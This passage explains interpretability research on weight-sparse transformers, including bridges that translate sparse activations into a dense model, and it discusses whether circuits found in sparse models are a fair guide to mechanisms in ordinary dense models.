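Gao and colleagues have some evidence against it. They studied a sparse model and found that it fails on long nested lists, and dense models of similar ability fail on them too. This suggests that both kinds of model estimate depth by averaging, but many other mechanisms could also fail on long lists. Finding the average inside the dense model would be stronger evidence.

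Researchers also tried to connect sparse and dense models directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to a channel that predicts colons had a weaker effect. The sparse model's variables can therefore control the dense model, but this doesn't show that the dense model computes them in the same way, because the sparse model, like a transcoder, was trained to match it.

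Another reply is that a sparse model could be worth understanding for its own sake. In a post about the work, *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers say they mainly hope to train one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. They say such a model could help greatly in developing a general theory of cognition. They think it unlikely that anyone will train the most capable models this way, so the objection still needs an answer for those models. The evidence so far comes from a few simple tasks.

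The best way to test whether mechanisms in sparse models are a fair guide to those in ordinary ones may be to increase sparsity gradually. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models of about 416 million parameters trained to predict steps in formal proofs, with none, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of their weights held at zero. If a mechanism stayed recognisable from the dense model to the sparsest, its sparse version would be a fair guide to the ordinary one. An abrupt change between levels would mean that it was not. As the paper's title indicates, the result may also depend on how researchers extract the circuits and compare them.
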